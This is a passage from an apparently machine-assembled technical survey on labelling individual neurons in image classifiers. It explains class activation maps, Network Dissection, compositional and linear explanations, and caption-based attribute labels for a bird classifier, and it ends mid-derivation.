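# Text Labels for Individual Neurons in Image Classifiers

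## Neurons, labels and heat maps in an image classifier

Neuron labelling methods describe the inside of an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. The methods pick one neuron and attach a word or phrase, such as "yellow head", to describe what makes it respond. They belong to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers find the words by comparing a neuron's responses with images that people have annotated, and others have a language model write them. A statement like "this neuron detects yellow heads" is more ambiguous than it looks, because it can mean at least four things. Readers need to know what a neuron computes and what happens to its output to tell these meanings apart.

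### From pixels to class scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a family of classifiers that differ mainly in depth. ResNet-18, for example, has 18 layers with learned weights, and ResNet-152 has 152. Labelling studies have used these networks for years, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) still uses convolutional neurons from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Following one photograph through ResNet-50 shows every part of the network that matters for labels.

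The photograph enters as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters, each a small array of learned weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter slides over the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The resulting 112 by 112 grid of numbers is the filter's feature map. A "neuron" in a convolutional network is one such filter, or channel, together with its feature map.

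Later layers do the same to the previous layer's feature maps. The grid shrinks in stages to 56, 28, 14 and then 7 cells a side, while the number of neurons grows to 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 512 in ResNet-18. The layers are grouped into blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, channel by channel, and then sets every negative value to zero, so the final feature maps contain no negative numbers. A neuron there can be inactive or active to some degree, and whether its activity counts for or against a class depends only on the weights that come next.

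The first step is global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed as a replacement for the large fully connected layers at the end of older classifiers. It averages the 49 values of each feature map into one number, the pooled activation. The step has no weights to learn, and its output changes little when a pattern moves from one corner of the photograph to another, because the average discards position. Pooling reduces the photograph to a list of 2,048 numbers. A single linear layer then computes the class scores. It stores one weight for every pair of neuron and class. To score a class, it multiplies each pooled activation by its weight for that class and adds up the results plus a constant, the bias. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

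### Why studies favour the last convolutional layer

Most labelling work on these networks concentrates on the last convolutional layer, partly because its neurons respond to larger and more meaningful patterns. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an older classifier. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, while more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. People also find the fifth-layer neurons easier to name. The researchers showed raters the 15 image patches that a neuron responded to most strongly, along with a phrase another person had written for it, and asked whether the phrase described most of the patches. Raters accepted 91% of the phrases in the fifth layer and between 76% and 83% in the four layers below. These figures cover only neurons whose human-written phrase had passed an earlier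 round of rating, which was 194 of 256 in the fifth layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds that people had the most trouble with textures.

The last convolutional layer has a large advantage over earlier layers for whole objects, but its advantage for parts of objects is doubtful. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, trained a VGG-16 network to recognise scenes and matched its neurons against a long list of concepts. In the last convolutional layer they found neurons for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier they found neurons for 28 object classes and 25 parts. A label such as "yellow head" names a part and its colour, so for birds the usual argument that the last layer's neurons are more meaningful is a rather weak reason to choose that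 layer.

The other reason is the short path to the class scores, which only networks built like the ResNet have. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, and a neuron's effect on a class has to pass through all of them. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced such layers in several classifiers with average pooling and one linear layer, then retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in most cases, and by more for AlexNet. They could then rank the neurons of the last layer by their weight for any class. The top-ranked neurons for "lakeland terrier" responded to dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

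### One score taken apart

Suppose a bird classifier has only three neurons in its last convolutional layer, each with a 2 by 2 feature map. The table shows the calculation of the score for one class, the yellow warbler, without the bias.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Pooled activation | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
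| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Class activation map | 12.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | | | Score: 2.7 |

Each neuron's contribution to the class score is its pooled activation times its weight for that class. Neuron 1 adds 3.0, neuron 2 subtracts 0.5 because its weight is negative, and neuron 3 adds 0.2. These contributions sum to 2.7.

The bottom row is a heat map. Zhou and colleagues build it by applying the class weights to the feature maps cell by cell, before any averaging:

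M_c(x,y) = Σ_k w_k,c f_k(x,y)

Here f_k(x,y) is the value of neuron k's feature map at location (x,y), w_k,c is the weight of neuron k for class c, and M_c is the class activation map. In the top left cell the formula gives 1.5 × 8 − 1.0 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 12.2. The mean of the four cells is 2.7, which equals the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a sum, so their score is the sum of the map, which differs from the mean by a constant factor.) Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph and colouring it in produces a saliency map, which shows which regions raised or lowered the score. The map changes with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the researchers found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

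The heat map and the column of contributions are both computed from the products w_k,c f_k(x,y), one for every neuron at every location. Summing the products over neurons gives the heat map, which doesn't show how much each neuron contributed. The column averages them over locations instead, so it lists each neuron's contribution but not where in the image it arose. A text explanation adds labels to the neurons in this column. In *Semantic Network Interpretation*, a study of a bird classifier, Guo and Farrell measure a neuron's importance by the same product of pooled activation and class weight. They combine the neurons' labels according to this importance and put the highest-scoring attributes into a sentence of the form "This is a … because it has …". If neuron 1 is labeled "yellow head", the toy example becomes "This is a yellow warbler because it has a yellow head".

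The sentence contains more information than the heat map, but it is wrong if the neuron's label is wrong. The value of 12.2 in the top left corner of the heat map shows that something about the head raised the score, and it would be the same if the neuron responded to the shape of the beak. Bau and Zhu's group describes this as the difference between where a network looks and what it is looking for. The label supplies the "what", but the arithmetic doesn't test whether the label is correct. One can compute the heat map correctly without knowing what any neuron responds to.

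Neither form by itself explains why the network chose the warbler over other classes. The softmax compares scores across classes, and if the closest rival were another yellow-headed species with a weight of 1.4 for neuron 1, it would receive 2.8 from the same activation. "Yellow head" would then top the list of reasons for the warbler while giving it an advantage of only 0.2 over that rival. Guo and Farrell argue that heat maps have a similar problem, since the maps for two classes can overlap so heavily that they do not show why the network favoured one of them.

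### Top-activating images

Labels for neurons have to come from outside the network's arithmetic. Filters in the first layer work on pixels, so they can be displayed as small pictures that show an edge or a patch of colour. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains that filters in higher layers can't be projected directly to pixels in this way, because they work on the outputs of other filters. Researchers therefore run a large collection of images (the probing set) through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most strongly. Labels are most often based on these top-activating images, whether a person or a program writes them. Researchers often hide the parts of each image outside the region where the feature map is high, so that the viewer can see which part activated the neuron.

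Guo and Farrell object that a few examples cannot cover everything a neuron responds to. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 images. In a probing set of that size, the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly make up 0.03%. All 15 could show yellow heads while the next few hundred show yellow flowers, and a label based on the 15 would leave out the flowers.

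### Four claims in one label

On one reading, "this neuron detects yellow heads" means that the neuron fires only when a yellow head is present. Activations come in degrees, so "fires" needs a cutoff; a typical cutoff is the top 5% of activations in the probing set. The test measures the share of images containing yellow heads among those on which the neuron fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls this share recall because it treats the label as a prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth to recover. Other papers treat the neuron as a classifier of yellow heads and call the same share precision, so the two terms can swap meanings between studies.

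A stronger reading is that the neuron fires whenever a yellow head is present. Testing this requires taking all the images that contain yellow heads, from an annotated collection or an image generator, and measuring what share of them activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call this share precision. In their example, six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, since every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, but a precision of 0.5. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. The correlation score is a single figure that is sensitive to both kinds of error. It compares the neuron's activation with the presence of the concept over the whole probing set and needs no cutoff for the activations.

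Both shares depend on the probing set. A neuron that fires only on yellow heads in a collection of bird photographs may also fire on lemons, but testing it on bird photographs alone would not reveal this. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates whether a label captures what the neuron does from how stable the label is when the probing images change.

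The sentence may also mean that anyone who looked at the neuron's images would say "yellow heads" too. This can be false even when the label fits the images. For one AlexNet neuron, the procedure in *Network Dissection* produced the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and many of the same photographs would fit both. Only experiments with people can test this claim. Usually, participants see top-activating images with a phrase and judge whether the phrase fits. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that such ratings measure only recall, and only for the strongest activations. A high rating is good evidence that people accept the phrase for those images, but no evidence that other yellow heads activate the neuron. Some experiments omit the phrase and ask people to predict, from examples of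 strongly and weakly activating images, whether a new image will activate the neuron. These test whether people can recognize the pattern, whatever they would call it.

Finally, the sentence may mean that the network uses the neuron to recognise yellow heads on the way to its decision. The class weights give a first indication, and the standard test is to remove the neuron, by setting its output to zero, and see which predictions change. Bau and colleagues removed four of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the network relied on those four neurons, but not that it relied on them as detectors of snow and mountains, because removing a neuron has the same effect whatever its label. In the toy example,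 setting neuron 1 to zero drops the warbler's score from 2.7 to −0.3 whether the neuron is labelled "yellow head" or "lemon". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes this objection to intervention studies in general, which identify what a model relies on but leave open whether the neuron encodes the concept in its label.

A claim that the classifier uses yellow heads therefore needs both a test that removes the neuron and separate evidence that the neuron's activity follows yellow heads. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argue that a neuron may also need one description for what activates it and another for what its activity does to the output. For example, a neuron could fire on yellow heads and have its largest weight, a negative one, in the score of a black-headed species. "Yellow head" would describe its input well, but its main effect on the output would be to lower that species' score.

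## Labels found by matching neurons to annotated images

The most direct way to test whether a neuron responds to yellow heads is to compare the active parts of its feature map with outlines of the heads that people have drawn on photographs. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes this comparison for every neuron in a layer and every concept in a large collection of annotated images, then names each neuron after the concept that fits best. Later methods in this family mostly change one part of the scheme, such as the score, the range of activations it covers, or the form a name can take.

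### How Network Dissection names a neuron

The probing set, Broden, merges five existing image collections. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel. Scene and texture names apply to a whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several names. For example, a black pixel in a region marked "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". However, the method tests these names only one at a time, so a neuron for yellow heads could get the name "head" or "yellow" but not both.

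For each neuron, the method collects the values of its feature maps at every location in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. Thresholds differ between neurons, but the total active area is the same for all of them. The method then enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x) for neuron k and image x. The annotations supply a second mask, L_c(x), for the pixels that belong to concept c. The score is the area the two masks share, divided by the area they cover together (intersection over union, or IoU):

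IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The pixel counts cover the whole probing set, except for images that have no annotation of the concept's type. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, heads cover 300, and the two overlap on 40, the score is 40 / (100 + 300 − 40), or 0.11. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label. Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

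That cut-off is low. Let r be the share of the neuron's active area that lies on the concept, and p the share of the concept's area on which the neuron is active. These are pixel versions of a label's recall and precision, and they determine the score:

1/IoU = 1/r + 1/p − 1

A neuron reaches 0.04 when r and p are both about 8%, so it can count as a head detector even if more than nine tenths of its strongest activity falls outside heads. This match is far better than chance, since a neuron unrelated to heads would be active on roughly 0.5% of their area, but it is much weaker than what people ordinarily mean by "detects heads".

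Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Because the active area is fixed at 0.5% of all locations, a concept that covers 10% of them cannot score above 0.05, even if every active pixel lies on it. A feature map with 7 or 14 cells a side is also too coarse to trace the outline of a small object. In a 2020 study of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues examined a neuron whose overlap with outlined airplanes was only 0.09. A single cut-off on the neuron's peak activation still separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. IoU measures only how well a neuron outlines a concept, so a neuron with a low score can still be fairly good at detecting which images contain that concept.

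### Detectors by layer and by network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* includes a table that groups neurons of an AlexNet scene classifier by the kind of concept they respond to. The table covers only neurons for which raters had accepted a human-written phrase. Its last row gives the share of those neurons for which raters also accepted the automatic label.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
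|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| With an accepted human phrase | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

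In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human phrases, and the gap depended heavily on the type of concept. For textures, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the automatic labels (86%) than of the human ones (81%).

To compare networks, the researchers count unique detectors, which are the distinct concepts that match at least one neuron. Ten neurons that match "dog" therefore count once. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising the many objects in a scene helps to classify it. The ranking partly reflects size, because a large ResNet has 2,048 neurons in that layer and AlexNet has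 256. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors as a share of all neurons. The 2020 counts for VGG-16 are not directly comparable with these, because that study used a looser threshold (the top 1%) and a longer list of 1,825 concepts, outlined by a segmentation model instead of by people.

A layer's width has its own effect on the number of detectors. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 neurons, accuracy hardly changed but the number of unique detectors rose. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more. Training also affects which detectors develop and how many. A network that was trained to colour grey photographs, and so never received colour as input, developed almost no colour neurons. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors without reducing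 accuracy.

### Rotating the layer

Counts like these rely on the assumption that a single neuron is a sensible thing to name. At each location, a layer with 256 neurons outputs 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Any weighted mixture of neurons is another direction in that space. Earlier researchers had found that the images with the highest values along random directions looked as coherent as those that activate single neurons. If that were generally true, readers would learn nothing special about the network from a neuron's label, because almost any mixture of neurons would yield an equally good one.

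Bau and colleagues tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. They applied a random rotation to the output of AlexNet's fifth layer, making each new coordinate a mixture of all 256 neurons. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can apply the inverse and leave the network's predictions unchanged. When they ran Network Dissection on the new coordinates as though these were neurons, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller losses, which grew steadily with the angle.

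In the extended paper, the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. To check that a network can also learn from rotated coordinates, they retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier that had started at 50.3% accuracy. It reached 51.9% with the original coordinates and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

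This is good evidence that training aligns individual neurons with nameable concepts more closely than random directions, and that accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. It also suggests why the earlier work saw no difference. The top-activating images for some rotated coordinates, including one for heads, looked highly consistent, and only the score over the whole probing set showed that these coordinates matched their concepts less well than the best single neurons did. But the experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show that a neuron is the best direction for its concept.

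### Concepts spread over many neurons

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compare single neurons with directions fitted to a concept. They argue that a network usually needs far more concepts to interpret a complex scene than a layer has neurons. At least some concepts must therefore involve several neurons at once, which is known as distributed coding.

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and with Broden's annotations. For each of 682 concepts with outlines, they chose the neuron with the highest IoU on one set of images. They also learned a weight for every neuron in the layer for each concept, and predicted the concept at each location where the weights of the neurons above their thresholds had a positive sum. They scored both kinds of prediction on held-out images. For 1,189 concepts, they also used pooled activations to predict whether the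 concept occurs anywhere in an image.

On average, combinations of neurons did much better than single neurons. In the fifth layer they equalled or beat the best single neuron for 75.7% of concepts at outlining and 88.1% at classification. In the first layer the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. Even for colours, which seem simple, the combination was up to four times as good. Across other architectures, combining neurons improved performance two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled images, and five- to sixfold in networks trained without labels. Most of the exceptions seem to be due to poor fitting. Of the 133 fifth-layer concepts that the combination classified worse than the best single neuron, 103 had 20 training examples or fewer.

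The number of neurons needed to represent a concept depends on the concept and the task. Outlining a concept in an image worked best with about 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, performance levelled off at around 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other types of concept. In many photographs of a dog or a train, the best single neuron for that concept marked no part of it, often because no part of the neuron's feature map exceeded the threshold.

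Neurons also help represent more than one concept. One fifth-layer neuron was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In every layer, some neurons were the best match for many concepts, and in most layers a substantial share were not the best match for any. Concepts can also be combined by adding and subtracting their learned weights. For example, "grass" minus "green" plus "blue" gives a direction whose nearest concept is "sky".

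Net2Vec looks for neurons that detect a given concept, while a label describes a given neuron, so Net2Vec's results don't directly measure how well labels fit. The label "dog" has a recall of 1 for a neuron that is active only on dogs, even if the layer needs fifteen other neurons to find all the dogs. A fitted combination also has 256 adjustable weights, so its success shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers combine the neurons in the same way. Single neurons still matter within the combinations, since for 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, a neuron's own overlap score correlated significantly with the weight it received.

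### Formulas instead of names

If a neuron responds to sheep, horses and cows, its label could list all three. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, keep the threshold and the score of Network Dissection but let the label be a logical formula built from concepts using AND, OR and NOT. The formula for the yellow-head neuron could be "head AND yellow". They label one neuron in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

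The method computes each formula's mask pixel by pixel from the masks of its parts. Using NOT can improve a label's score. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels and water covers 200, with 60 in common. The label "water" then scores 60 / 240, or 0.25. If 100 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on only 5 of those, "water AND NOT blue" covers the other 100 water pixels, and the neuron is active on 55 of them. The score rises to 55 / 145, or 0.38.

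With 1,105 concepts, there are too many possible formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every available concept and operator, scores the results, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. This can miss the best formula overall, because the search discards a part that scores badly alone before combining it with anything. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, published in 2025, addresses this weakness.

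Longer formulas fit better. Mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, then levelled off. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05 and was misleading because the neuron responds to sports fields in general. The score rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball stadiums, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields and railings.

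Part of this gain is automatic. Adding a concept with OR raises the score whenever the ratio of active to inactive pixels in the area it adds is greater than the current IoU. At a score of 0.059, the neuron needs to be active on only about 6% of the new area. This is about eleven times the chance level, so the search does not pick concepts at random, but a concept that has little to do with the first one can still raise the score. Mu and Andreas have one indication that the longer formulas capture something real. The classifier was more accurate on images that activated neurons with high scores (a correlation of 0.31), and this relationship grew stronger as the formulas grew longer.

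They also read the ten-concept formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 31% of the neurons were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts in the formula, and that the other 88 had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of the 88, the words were related, such as several kinds of tower. Ten had the form "this but not that". The remaining 28 are the hardest to understand from the text of their labels, because the images share a visible pattern that the words don't convey. For example, one neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Its images share vertical rails, but the annotations have no name for these, so a reader who saw only the formula would think the neuron was polysemantic.

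*Mechanistic?* (2024), which discusses interpretability work on language models, describes polysemanticity as a core problem for analyzing single neurons. In image classifiers, estimates of how common polysemanticity is depend on how much of a neuron's activity researchers examine.

### Several ranges of activation

All the methods described so far label only the top 0.5% or 1% of a neuron's values. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, use a standard clustering algorithm to divide all of a neuron's non-zero values into five ranges, then search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. To make this practical, they use a faster search that estimates the highest score a formula could reach from the sizes and positions of the masks. The search computes the exact score for an average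 of 129 formulas per neuron instead of 39,656, which reduces the time per neuron from about an hour to under two minutes.

The table gives averages for the last layer of a ResNet-18. The final column is the share of ranges, across 128 neurons, for which the search returned what La Rosa and colleagues call an unspecialised label.

| Range of activation | IoU | Share of active area on the concept | Share of concept area that is active | Unspecialised |
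|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single concept | 0.05 | 14% | 15% | – |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | – |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU and the least informative labels. Most of these labels are combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which apply to nearly every image. The researchers ran the same search on untrained networks, and every range produced labels of this kind. Two large masks overlap substantially even when they are unrelated, so a high IoU doesn't show that a label is good unless one knows what the search returns for a random neuron.

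Above the lowest activation ranges, some neurons become more specific as activation rises. One neuron was active on streets in every range, but in increasingly particular settings. Others respond to unrelated things in different ranges, such as one neuron labelled with windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels of all its ranges were related, and by that standard about 85% of the 128 neurons they inspected were polysemantic. Much of the rise from 31% comes from the stricter test, because five formulas give more chances of a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also note that the judgement is subjective.

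### Ranking images and adding up concepts

Outlines take a lot of work to draw, but a method that works on whole images needs only a list of what each image contains. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) proposed INVERT, which compares pooled activations instead of the overlap of masks. Across all pairs of one image with the concept and one without, INVERT computes the share in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more. This share is the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for an unrelated concept and 1 for perfect separation. INVERT needs no threshold and takes the order of all the images into account. A beam search over combinations of concepts with AND, OR and NOT then finds the formula with the highest AUC.

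The AUC has a standard statistical test, so INVERT can attach a p-value to each label. One deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels INVERT found for the same neuron all had p-values below 0.005. But the test assumes that someone chose the label before looking at the data. The best formula from a search through many will look significant more often than it should.

The method also exposes a conflict between precise labels and broad ones. Left to itself, the search tends to return one narrow class that covers very few images. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one ResNet-18 neuron, raising the minimum had this effect:

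| Formula | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

A label for a rare concept can have a high AUC, such as 0.96, but low recall. The first formula covers about 150 of the 50,000 images. If 4% of the other images activate the neuron more strongly than a typical image in that group, that is about 2,000 images. These vehicles rank far above average in activation, but most of the images that activate the neuron as strongly could show something else.

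In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) predict a neuron's activation instead of using logical formulas. They were motivated by an experiment in which they set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error that also takes confidence into account) changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the probing set, accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. The most activating images have a disproportionate effect, especially in later layers, but a label based only on the top 100 ignores nearly all of the neuron's effect.

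Their labels are weighted sums. The hypothetical label "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat" predicts an activation of 2.7 for an image that certainly contains a dog and no cat, 1.5 for a cat alone, and 4.2 for both. If the presence of a concept is uncertain, its probability takes the place of 1 or 0:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i P(c_i | x)

Here s(x) is the predicted activation for image x, and w_i is the weight of concept c_i. The label "dog OR cat" could not show that one of the two animals activates the neuron more than the other.

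The probabilities come from annotations where these exist, and otherwise from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng first fit weights for all the concepts to 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. To build a short label, they then repeatedly try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights, add the one that improves the prediction most, and refit. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement becomes too small. One label begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". The paper's plot of activations shows a neuron that responds to snow and skiing when it is strongly active and to dog-like animals at lower levels.

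Because the labels take different forms, they can be compared only by turning each into a predicted activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this for four types. A single name predicts activation wherever the concept is present, and a weighted sum is already a prediction. Logical formulas require probabilities instead of true and false. For labels that have a separate formula for each of several activation ranges, the prediction is the middle of the range whose formula fits the image.

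Each gain in accuracy makes the label harder to read. A label with five ranges can contain fifteen concepts, and one with ten weights requires the reader to do arithmetic. The extra words are also hard to turn into a sentence like "This is a yellow warbler because it has a yellow head". A person would replace the ten-concept formula for sports grounds with "sports fields" and lose only the exceptions, but the search can use that phrase only if it is on its list. For their bird classifier, Guo and Farrell keep a distribution over attributes for each neuron and condense it into words only at the end.

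### Concepts missing from the annotations

These methods can only return concepts on their list, so a neuron that detects something else usually gets a wrong label instead of no label. Bau and colleagues warn that even a neuron with a clear meaning will score badly if Broden lacks the concept. A search over formulas can instead combine listed concepts that happen to overlap with the neuron's activations, as it did for the vertical rails neuron. Even ten-concept formulas leave much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained, and Mu and Andreas suggest missing concepts, noise and neuron errors as reasons.

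The problem is worse when the annotated images differ from those the network was trained on. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20K, a set of annotated scene images, to label the neurons of a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. At the highest activations, the best-aligned concepts included "pool table" (IoU 0.33) and "car" (0.22). These scores are several times the usual average for that activation range, but the labels do not help explain how the network tells birds apart.

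Their remedy is a segmentation model with an open vocabulary. The user writes a list of concepts, such as species, colours and parts of birds, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits best. The rest of the procedure is the search over five ranges of activation. For the bird classifier's highest range, the mean IoU was 0.077 with the open vocabulary, 0.052 with the human annotations of ADE20K, and 0.029 with a segmentation model restricted to a fixed list. The restricted model tended to assign the labels "bird" or "animal". In a study with 100 participants, its labels got the best rating for alignment with the images (3.83 out of 5, against 3.32 for the open vocabulary), because "bird" is correct for any picture of a bird. For relevance to the task, the open vocabulary scored 4.30 and the fixed list 2.59.

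Replacing human outlines with a model's hardly affects the scores, but it changes many of the labels. On a scene classifier that had both kinds of outline, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's, but only 56% of the labels in that range were the same. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" instead of "video player", and others are errors, as when the segmentation model mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. Because different labels can get similar scores, the score alone isn't enough to tell which label is right. Bykov and colleagues make the related objection that when a method relies on a second model, that model may itself be hard to explain.

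An open list at least lets users add missing concepts. One neuron in the scene classifier had been labelled "trade name", but its images suggested shops and shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't annotate. La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts and ran the search again, and the new label included them and had a higher IoU. The user changes only the list and the search still chooses the label, so a bad suggestion does no harm if it overlaps less with the neuron than the existing concepts do. But someone has to look at the images and think of the missing concept first. *LINE* (2026) instead uses a language model to generate labels iteratively, and compares them with INVERT's by how well they predict activations. Visual patterns such as vertical lines remain difficult for the segmentation approach even when the user can name them, because current segmentation models mostly outline objects.

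## A full study of one network: attribute labels for a bird classifier

Network Dissection depends on images in which people have outlined the concepts. Guo and Farrell instead label the neurons of a bird classifier with words from captions. People wrote these captions about whole photographs, in phrases such as "yellow head", without marking where anything was. Guo and Farrell assign the labels to neurons, then use the same labels in sentences about single predictions. They also remove neurons from the network and ask people to rate the labels.

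The study exists in two versions. In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) presented the method and tested it automatically by checking whether the labels could locate body parts and find images. Guo and Farrell published the final version in January 2022 at a workshop of WACV, a computer vision conference. It replaces those tests with human ratings and measurements of selectivity.

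### Attributes from captions

The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a standard collection covering 200 bird species, with about 6,000 training images and 5,800 test images. Each image has five captions. A program tags the part of speech of each word in the captions and extracts phrases that join an adjective to a noun, such as "red crown". This gives 9,649 attributes. The collection also has a fixed list of 312 attributes that annotators marked for every image, such as a grey back or a bill longer than the head. Guo and Farrell concede that this list may be more accurate, but they prefer the captions because the phrases are more varied and detailed.

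Captions include only what people happened to mention, so if nobody mentions a bird's yellow head, the method treats the head as not yellow. People may also use different names for the same feature. For one bird in the earlier version, two captions mention a red cheek patch and a third mentions a "red malar strip". These are presumably the same mark, but the method counts them as different attributes. Guo and colleagues suggest, as future work, grouping phrases with similar meanings.

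### A probability for every attribute

Because a neuron can respond to several concepts, the method gives each neuron a probability for every attribute instead of a single name. The starting point is Bayes' rule:

p(t|f) ∝ p(f|t) p(t)

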